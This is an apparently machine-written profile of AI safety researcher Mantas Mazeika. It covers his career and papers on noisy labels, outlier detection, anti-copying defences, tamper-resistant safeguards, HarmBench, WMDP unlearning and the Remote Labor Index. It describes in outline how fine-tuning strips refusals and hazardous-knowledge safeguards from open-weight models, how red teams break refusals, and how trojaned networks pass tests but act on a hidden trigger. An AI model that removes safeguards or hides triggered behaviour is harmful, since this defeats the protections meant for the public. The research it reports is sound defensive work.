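# Mantas Mazeika: Career and Research from Chicago and Illinois to the Center for AI Safety

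## Career: Chicago, Illinois and the Center for AI Safety

Mantas Mazeika is a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety. He is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco that Dan Hendrycks directs, and he has written papers with Hendrycks since 2018. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). In June 2026, CAIS (2026) announced his appointment to the scientific panel that advises European regulators under the EU's AI Act.

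Most of his recent papers concern language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. A developer can change how an existing model behaves by training it further. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and some people do this to remove the developer's safeguards. Mazeika is the last author of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which looks for safeguards that survive such attempts to remove them.

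He has also led work on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. HarmBench (2024) is a benchmark for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. The Remote Labor Index (2025) compares the work of AI systems with that of paid professionals. *Utility Engineering* (2025), another paper he led, examines whether the preferences of language models fit a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

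### Chicago

The earliest entry in *Mantas Mazeika*, his page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, is a preprint from February 2018. This preprint, *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018), is about training a classifier when many of the labels in its data are wrong. Mazeika lists his affiliation there as the University of Chicago, with an email address at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate computer science institute on the university's campus. He listed the same affiliation and address that December in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which is about training networks to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data.

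The TTIC address is probably connected to Kevin Gimpel, the last author of the February paper, who worked at the institute. In 2017, Gimpel and Hendrycks published a simple method for detecting unusual inputs, which Outlier Exposure uses as its baseline. Mazeika and Hendrycks may therefore have come to work together through Gimpel, though this is a guess. Hendrycks listed the University of California, Berkeley, as his affiliation on both 2018 papers, so the collaboration spanned two cities from its first year.

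Whether Mazeika earned a degree at Chicago is unconfirmed. An affiliation line shows where an author was studying or working when a paper came out, but not whether they were an undergraduate, a doctoral student or an employee. The 2026 CAIS announcement includes nothing about his education.

### The Illinois doctorate

The end of Mazeika's time at Illinois is better documented. *Final Defense of Mantas Mazeika* (2024), a calendar notice from the university's Siebel School of computer science, lists his doctoral defence on 29 March 2024 and his thesis title, *Toward Managing Catastrophic AI Risks*.

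The notice also shows that David Forsyth supervised him. It lists Forsyth as "Co-Chair and Director of Research", and director of research is the Illinois title for the person who supervises a doctoral dissertation. The other committee members were Svetlana Lazebnik, Bo Li and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge. Co-authorship alone would not have identified the supervisor. Forsyth co-wrote four of Mazeika's papers, but Li co-wrote more, and the three of them alone wrote *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), a study of how to stop people from copying a model through its answers. Hendrycks, who has published far more with Mazeika than either Forsyth or Li, was not on the committee.

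Forsyth has held a named chair at Illinois since 2014, after a professorship at Berkeley, and has written more than 130 papers on computer vision, computer graphics and machine learning, according to the TTIC faculty profile *Dr. David Forsyth*. The thesis is some distance from that work. It combines several partial protections against AI risk, on the view that no single one is enough: making systems harder to attack, finding hidden behaviour inside them, getting them to understand and respect human values, and removing obstacles to transparency. Mazeika had worked with Hendrycks on reliability and unusual inputs since 2018, so it seems more likely that he brought the subject of AI risk to Illinois than that he found it there. Forsyth is also an adjoint professor at TTIC, but Mazeika's link to Gimpel is enough to explain the 2018 e-mail address.

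The start date of his doctorate is less certain. Mazeika and Li first appear as coauthors in October 2021, on *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a paper on training agents in text games to behave morally. *How to Steer Your Adversary* followed in June 2022. He presumably enrolled after the Chicago papers of 2018 and by October 2021.

### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS does technical research on AI systems and what it calls conceptual research. On its *AI Safety Research* page, CAIS describes the conceptual work as frameworks for understanding present technical problems and papers on the risks that future AI poses to society. This work in the early summer of 2026 included an essay by Hendrycks on what survival and self-interest could mean for an AI that people can copy, pause or merge, and *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, a paper Mazeika co-authored. CAIS also wants its research to shape the rules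 under which companies build and deploy powerful AI, and it presented Mazeika's European appointment as part of that aim.

It is unclear when he joined. The announcement of that appointment says he "joined CAIS in 2024", which would fit a move straight from his doctorate, but he was already using the affiliation in June 2023, nine months before his defence. The title page of the survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives "Center for AI Safety" as the affiliation of all three and lists no Illinois affiliation for Mazeika.

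Both dates could be right. Doctoral students often work part-time, or for a summer, at the organisation that later hires them, and CAIS may be counting from the day he became a permanent employee. The announcement is imprecise about the timing, because directly after the 2024 date it credits him with research on catastrophic AI risks, and the *Overview* dates from 2023. The title page is better evidence for when the association began, because it was written at the time and the announcement came three years later. He was therefore working with CAIS in some capacity by June 2023, although CAIS dates his joining to 2024.

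### The collaboration with Hendrycks

dblp lists a little over thirty distinct works by Mazeika up to the end of 2025, and Hendrycks is a co-author of all but a handful. Their order on the title page has changed over the years. In machine learning the first author is by custom the person who did most of the work, and the last is the senior researcher who supervised the project or paid for it. The places in between mean less the longer the list grows.

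Mazeika and Hendrycks released nine preprints together from 2018 to the end of 2021, all with Hendrycks as first author. Mazeika is second author on four of them. His lowest position is fifth, on *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which became one of the most widely used tests of language models. In 2022 he began to lead papers himself. He wrote *How to Steer Your Adversary* without Hendrycks. *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, on predicting people's emotional reactions to videos, followed later that year, with Mazeika as first author and Hendrycks as last. They hold the same positions on HarmBench, *Utility Engineering* and the Remote Labor Index.

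Since 2024 Mazeika has also been listed last, as senior author, on some papers. He is the last of fifteen authors on the paper about tamper-resistant safeguards, just after Hendrycks, and the last of thirteen on *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). Hendrycks has also continued to lead papers, including the *Overview* and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), on which Mazeika is the fifteenth author. *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* lists Mazeika second to last and Hendrycks last.

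Mazeika seems to have started as a junior partner, then led projects, and later supervised other people's. This outline is probably right, since it rests on many papers over seven years and agrees with what else is known of his career. Single papers are much weaker evidence, and several of his would mislead anyone who applied the custom mechanically.

Hendrycks is listed first and Mazeika second on the 2018 paper on wrong labels, but a footnote marks them as equal contributors, which dblp does not show because it omits footnotes. The code for the paper's experiments is in a repository under Mazeika's account, whereas the code for Outlier Exposure is under Hendrycks's. Mazeika is the last of three authors on *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), but this does not imply that he supervised Hendrycks, since the last of three authors may simply be the third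 contributor.

Very large projects often drop the custom. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), a benchmark to which several hundred people contributed tasks, lists almost everyone alphabetically by first name, so Mantas Mazeika comes between Manaal Faruqui and Marco Baturan. The WMDP benchmark (2024) measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Its paper also proposes a method of unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. CAIS lists WMDP among the works to which Mazeika "has contributed", but his position as 24th of 46 authors on the conference version shows very little beyond the fact that he took part.

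### A competition and two advisory bodies

Mazeika's main work as an organiser was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, so it passes ordinary tests, but it gives the answer the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Entrants received a collection of trained networks and had to work out which contained trojans.

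The problem matters beyond deliberate sabotage because a network with a trojan can stand in for any system that behaves well under testing and differently elsewhere. The comparison is limited, since the organisers know what they planted, and a behaviour that arose by accident in training might leave quite different traces. Mazeika is the first author of the published account of the challenge, with Hendrycks second and Forsyth last. dblp lists it under the 2021 conference, but the competition belonged to the 2022 one. With the date corrected, Mazeika has no first-author paper before 2022.

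Mazeika was one of many writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, both the interim version, which dblp lists under 2024, and the full report of January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments commissioned after the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Both versions list Bengio and two lead authors first, then the writing group, which includes Mazeika, and then the senior advisers. The last two groups are each in alphabetical order, so Mazeika's position in the list doesn't indicate how much he wrote. Because the report aims to summarise a field whose experts disagree, his authorship is also poor evidence of his own opinion on any particular point.

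The European appointment is the most recent of these roles and the closest to government. The EU's AI Act set up the Scientific Panel as an independent body to advise national authorities and the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. The panel covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different uses, chiefly language models. According to CAIS, it has 60 members and gives technical guidance on assessing systemic risk, classifying and evaluating models, and supervising the market across borders.

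Classification directly affects companies because the Act places heavier duties on developers of models that it counts as posing systemic risk. Mazeika's own experience is in evaluation, as he spent several years building benchmarks. He is only one of sixty members, however, and the body has an advisory role, while the Commission and the national authorities handle enforcement.

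## Experiments on training methods, from noisy labels to tamper resistance

Mazeika's earliest papers are about training networks, and he returned to the subject in 2022 and 2024. All four methods in this section rely on the loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the answers in its training data. A classifier gives each possible class a probability. Its usual loss on one example, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled class. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way.

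### Noisy labels

A network trained this way learns the mistakes too if many of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are common in large datasets, whose makers often collect labels automatically from web pages. An attacker may also corrupt labels on purpose. Most earlier work assumed that nobody knew which labels to trust. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) assumed that the developer has a small set of examples with reliable labels, which is realistic because developers need such a set for testing anyway. Their method, the Gold Loss Correction, uses this set to estimate which mistakes the other labels contain.

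First, an ordinary classifier trains on the untrusted data and learns to predict the labels, errors included. The researchers then run it on the trusted examples. For each true class $i$, they average the probability that the classifier gives to each label $j$:

$$\widehat{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} \widehat{p}(\tilde{y}=j \mid x)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of trusted examples of class $i$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the possibly wrong label. The resulting matrix has one row per true class, which estimates how often examples of that class received each label.

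A second classifier then trains on all the data. Trusted examples get the usual loss. For an untrusted example, the method passes the classifier's prediction through the matrix before computing the loss, which converts a prediction of the true class into a prediction of the noisy label. Suppose that 30% of cat pictures are labeled "dog" and the rest are labeled correctly. If the classifier is certain that a picture shows a cat, the correction turns this into 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The loss on a picture wrongly labeled "dog" is then $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.20. Without the correction, the loss would be very large and would push the classifier towards labeling cats as dogs. After training, the researchers use the classifier's predictions without the correction.

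To test this, they corrupted the labels of standard datasets at eleven levels, from none to complete, and measured the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method averaged 6.9% error. Training without correction gave 42.6%, and training on the trusted examples alone gave 29.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method averaged 30.2%, compared with 53.7% without correction.

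Consistent labeling mistakes were easier to correct than random ones. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 data trusted, the error was 27.1% when the corruption swapped one class for another and 42.4% when it spread labels evenly across classes. A consistent swap preserves the information in the labels, so the matrix can recover it.

The closest competing method also estimates a matrix from trusted data, but it counts the first classifier's top predictions instead of averaging its probabilities. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, at 14.2%, but came within half a point on film reviews and was slightly ahead on photographs of house numbers. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having trusted data and estimating a matrix at all.

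Artificial corruption also favours the method, because the researchers generated it from the kind of matrix that the method estimates. Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from online shops, has real labelling errors. Using its 50,000 human-checked labels as the trusted set, Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.67% accuracy, against 78.24% for an earlier method. This improvement is far smaller than the artificial tests would suggest.

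### Outlier Exposure

A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane, but it may still confidently label it as one or the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 detector treats an input as unusual if the classifier's highest class probability is low, so it misses unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with confidence.

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about such inputs. The developer collects a large, varied set of outliers, which need not resemble the ones the system will meet in use, and adds a second term to the loss:

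$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the normal data. In the second, $H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))$ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's prediction for an outlier $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

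With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives each class 0.1, and the second term takes its lowest possible value, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If the classifier puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other nine, the term is $-(0.1 \ln 0.91 + 0.9 \ln 0.01)$, or about 4.15. With a weight of 0.5, the confident prediction adds about 0.93 more to the total loss than the uniform one, so training spreads the probability out to reduce the loss.

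The main measure was the false alarm rate, the share of normal images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. Averaged over several kinds of outlier absent from training, it fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. A classifier of house numbers improved at detecting emojis and photographed letters, though its training outliers were natural images. Classification seemed to suffer little, with error on CIFAR-10 rising from 5.16% to 5.27%, and error fell to 4.26% when the network trained with outliers from the start.

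Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the approach behind all such detectors. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes fits an input, while a detector is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier can be uncertain about a normal but ambiguous photograph, and confident about a strange one that shares the features it uses to separate trucks from cars. They argue that adding outliers to the training data does not solve this, because the classifier still has only the normal classes to choose from, and the features that reveal one kind of outlier often fail to reveal another.

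If they are right, Outlier Exposure should help least when the outliers closely resemble the normal data. The 2018 results partly support this. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random outlier as stranger than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50%. When the normal data were CIFAR-100 and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The two sets share no classes, but CIFAR-10's cars and trucks look much like CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. A scene classifier also improved little on new types of scene, from 61.5% to 63.1%.

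Results were better in other close cases. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. For a classifier trained on 200 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and tested against other ImageNet classes, it rose from 72.8% to 97.9%, but the training outliers were also ImageNet photographs, so this result is also consistent with the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 detector improved as they raised the number of outlier classes from ten to thirty, but hardly improved beyond fifty.

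Faulty benchmarks may account for some of the failures in this field. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as an outlier. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. The same error cannot explain the weak CIFAR-100 result, because the classes there do not overlap.

The objection therefore seems right about close outliers but too sweeping as a verdict on the method, which improved detection on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried. Their finding that Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy is more damaging. In their experiment, accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar objects in altered form, such as noisy images, and it also fell on normal images. The effect on normal images was much smaller in the 2018 paper, which may be because Li and colleagues used a different network and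 different outliers. The 2018 paper has no accuracy figures for altered images, so it doesn't address the loss there. A developer who wants a system to classify a blurred photograph correctly, and not merely flag it, has good reason to hesitate before using the method.

### Gradient redirection

In the first two methods, the developer controls the training. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) tried to influence training done by someone else. Companies often keep a model's weights private and sell access to its answers. A customer can send the model many inputs, record the probabilities it returns and train a copy on them. Companies can make copying harder by returning only the top few probabilities, but honest customers then get less information too.

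Gradient redirection keeps the full list of probabilities and alters it slightly. For an answer $y$, the copier's training moves the copy's weights in the direction $G^{\mathsf{T}}y$, where row $i$ of the matrix $G$ is the gradient of the copy's log-probability for class $i$. The owner chooses a direction $z$ and looks for an altered answer $\tilde{y}$ that pushes the copy as far that way as possible:

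$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \ \langle G^{\mathsf{T}}\tilde{y},\, z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \tilde{y}_i = 1,\quad \tilde{y}_i \ge 0,\quad \|\tilde{y}-y\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The first two conditions keep the answer a valid list of probabilities. The third requires the absolute changes to the probabilities to sum to at most $\epsilon$. Since any probability taken from one class goes to another, the owner can move at most $\epsilon/2$.

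Each class has a value, which is how much raising its probability would push the copy towards $z$. The owner moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. For example, if the original answer is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class has the lowest value and the third the highest, and the total change is limited to 0.2, then the altered answer is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The top choice stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues proved that this procedure is optimal and found a way to get the values without computing the whole of $G$, which would be impractical for a large network.

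The owner cannot see the copier's network, so the full defence uses a stand-in network trained on the inputs the copier sent. It also uses the same direction $z$ for every answer, so that the alterations add up instead of cancelling out. In one test, the copier used images related to CIFAR-10 and, without a defence, built a copy with 9% error. The defence raised the copy's error to 16.4%, compared with 12.6% under the best competing defence, and reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by one percentage point.

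The protection is limited, and it requires large alterations. With a limit of 0.1, the copy's error was only 9.5%. Raising the limit to 0.5, which allows up to a quarter of the probability to be moved, increased the error to 15.5%, but a copy that is right about 84% of the time may still be good enough for many purposes. On photographs of 200 bird species, an older defence that gives false answers to suspicious queries did better in most settings. The experiments also assumed that the copier sends every query before starting to train, which gives the owner time to prepare the stand-in.

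### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

An owner who publishes the weights gives up this kind of control, because users then have direct access to the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build the protection into the weights. A footnote credits Mazeika and Hendrycks with equal advising. The paper is concerned with malicious use, but it also warns that developers may be legally liable for failing to take reasonable care if anyone can easily adapt their models to cause serious harm.

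The team aimed to increase the computing power needed for tampering, without trying to make tampering impossible. They assumed an attacker who has the weights but limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers with a large share of the computing power used for the original training, because these attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

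Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then repeats a cycle. The program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard has survived and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will do less damage. A second term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities:

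$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. The team found that rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions worked throughout the attack. With the more obvious choice for this term, maximizing the attacker's own loss, the model resisted only the first few steps of fine-tuning.

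They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%. A lower score means a better safeguard. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over as many as 26 attacks. The last column gives accuracy on general questions before and after the team added TAR.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning | General knowledge |
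|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Fine-tuning undid most of what the earlier methods had achieved, while models trained with TAR still scored fairly close to random guessing. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with others.

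A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR's resistance to attacks unlike those in its training also varied. The team chose the test attacks itself, and added some after those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes independent tests more important.

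Knight (2024) covered the work in WIRED that August, in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes a rival approach and reports that filtering the data before the main training makes open-weight models resistant to tampering. According to the University of Oxford, whose researchers took part, the filtered models resisted later malicious updates. Filtering has an advantage over suppressing knowledge afterwards, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But filtering has to come before the main training, so unlike TAR, it can't start from a finished model.

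*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) later concluded that bad actors can trivially subvert current safeguards on open-weight models. In May 2026 the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 models of one type with the ability to refuse removed, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts suggest that removing safeguards had become routine by 2026, but they do not measure harmful use or test TAR itself.

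## Benchmarks of knowledge, harm and paid work

The tamper-resistance experiments used one benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge and another, MMLU, to check that the model kept its general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the older of the two. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), its test set has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing among the four options gives 25% on average.

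Some early models barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. *UL2* (2022) reports 39.2% for Google's 20-billion-parameter model of the same name and 27.5% for a version of Google's older T5. Two years later Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with less than half as many parameters as UL2, scored over 67% before the tamper-resistance team altered it. By late 2025 the strongest models were so close to the top of such tests that their scores hardly differed. A high score is also little evidence of how well a model can do a job such as a lawyer's, which rarely involves choosing from four given answers.

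### HarmBench

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and red teams try to get around the refusals. Before 2024, red teams' results were hard to compare because each team tended to choose its own requests and its own rule for what counted as success. A team that reported breaking a model 80% of the time might have used milder requests or a more generous rule than a team that reported 50%.

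*HarmBench* (2024) provided a common test for comparing the methods, much as Mazeika's Trojan Detection Challenge had done for finding hidden behaviour. It has a fixed set of harmful requests, sorted by subject (such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm) and by form. The forms are plain requests, requests with a realistic context or a picture, and requests for copyrighted text. The score is the share of requests that a given method gets a given model to carry out.

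A language model trained for the purpose classifies each answer by whether it carries out the request. The first comparison covered 18 red-teaming methods and 33 models, or up to 594 pairings, each with a whole set of answers, which was too many for people to read. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the classifier agrees with human judgments about as often as GPT-4 does.

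In that comparison, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack method, but none of the methods worked on all the models. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family. The team also proposed a way of training models to refuse more reliably. It gave the best results then known against one automated attack, which does not establish robustness to attacks in general.

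HarmBench has no single current score because each result applies to one model tested with one attack method. A low success rate means that the methods tried so far mostly failed, and someone may later develop a better one. The judge also does not test whether harmful instructions would work if followed, so a response can count as a success even if the model gets the chemistry wrong.

### WMDP

WMDP tests whether a model has hazardous knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions are proxies for information too dangerous to publish. Unlearning should lower a model's WMDP score without harming its general knowledge, which MMLU measures, so researchers usually report both scores.

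The unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested on these questions is called RMU. It works on the activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a text. Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{forget}}}\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{retain}}}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

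Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one layer of the model under training, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the activation at the same layer of the original model. The first term pushes activations on hazardous documents towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

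Scrambling the model's response to a subject may hide the knowledge without removing it. The tamper-resistance results give this some support, since fine-tuning undid most of the effect of earlier safeguards. Hidden knowledge seems the more likely explanation for most of the recovery, because a few hundred steps is very little training for learning a subject from scratch. But fine-tuning on hazardous documents can also teach the material afresh, so a recovered score does not prove that the model already had the knowledge.

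Researchers were still using WMDP in November 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer unlearning method with RMU on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. Models treated with the new method scored lower on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on MMLU. That is an improvement by the benchmark's measure, but accuracy on the questions doesn't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back. Even before unlearning, a high score shows only that a model can pick out correct facts, while making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill.

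### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (2024), on which Mazeika is a middle author, is named for the practice of presenting general capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company could train a bigger model and announce that it had made AI safer because the model scored higher on a safety benchmark. The team gave dozens of models a general capability score and correlated it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. Scores on those benchmarks will rise with ordinary progress in AI, so a higher score doesn't show whether safety research contributed.

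The property may still matter a great deal. A model that makes fewer factual errors is more useful and probably less dangerous, whatever caused the improvement. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a low correlation too.

MMLU fails the test by design because it measures general capability. The raw WMDP score should mostly fail too, since a model that knows more biology will tend to know more hazardous biology. Unlearning researchers instead look for a fall in the WMDP score while MMLU stays level, which a general gain in capability cannot produce. HarmBench probably does better than either, because larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, although size within a family is only a rough substitute for a capability score.

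### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is openly a measure of capability, designed to resemble paid work more closely than an exam can. CAIS built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues described it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). A footnote lists the first six authors, including Mazeika, as equal contributors.

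The benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects with a combined price of $143,991. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the team samples of work they had already done. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One project is to make five short animations of a pair of earbuds, and another is to build a browser game in which falling objects merge. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was about $633 and the median $200.

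An AI agent, a model with tools that can work through many steps on its own, receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare this version with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for nearly finished work.

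The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's other checks are more convincing. It reviewed every case the judges had passed, and two members re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no good work wrongly rejected. A sample of 50 is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

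That score was 2.5%, achieved by Manus, an agent made by a Chinese company. The published rates are all multiples of 1/240, so readers can work out how many projects each agent completed.

| Agent at launch | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 |
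| GPT-5, computer use | 0.8% | 2 | $858 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 |

"Dollars earned" is the total that the human professionals had charged for the projects an agent completed. It can differ a lot from the automation rate, which counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more. GPT-5, working through a graphical desktop, completed two projects and earned as much as Grok 4.

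Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. With only six completed projects, this is weak evidence that the agents could do only the cheap jobs. A few expensive projects account for much of the total, so an agent that succeeded at random would usually miss them and show the same pattern. The price is also missing for about 5% of the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also track what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole bundle when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

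$$1-\frac{\sum \min\left(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\right)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}$$

Here $\text{cost}(H)$ is the professional's price and $\text{cost}(AI_j)$ is the cost of running agent $j$, which counts as infinite if the agent fails. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $200 and $1,000, and an AI completes only the first, for $5. The automation rate is 50%, but the two projects together now cost $1,005 instead of $1,200, so autoflation is about 16%.

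Most of the failures at launch were clear. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio editing, advertisements and logos, written reports, and interactive charts.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The top score on the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* stayed below 5% into early 2026. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Opus 4.6 at 4.17%. In July 2026 the two organizations added three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%, the highest score on the leaderboard.

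News reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The first score of 16.1% came from 35 successes in those 218 projects, and would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240.

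Scale Labs gives no margin of error for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus at launch. The rise is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the agents at launch.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better models, because the test conditions also changed. At launch, agents in the team's own desktop set-up had an hour per project, and the spending limit was $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up that allows up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. The new set-up also gives agents over 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when a task needs one, and a second AI that criticizes the work and sends it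 back for revision.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) had already suspected that the first tests understated what the models could do. But the team told them that Opus 4.5 still scored under 4% with much more time and better software than the launch agents had. Better conditions alone evidently did little for the models of that period. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same July round, though with three times the budget. Most of the increase probably comes from the models, but nobody has run an old model under the full July conditions to check.

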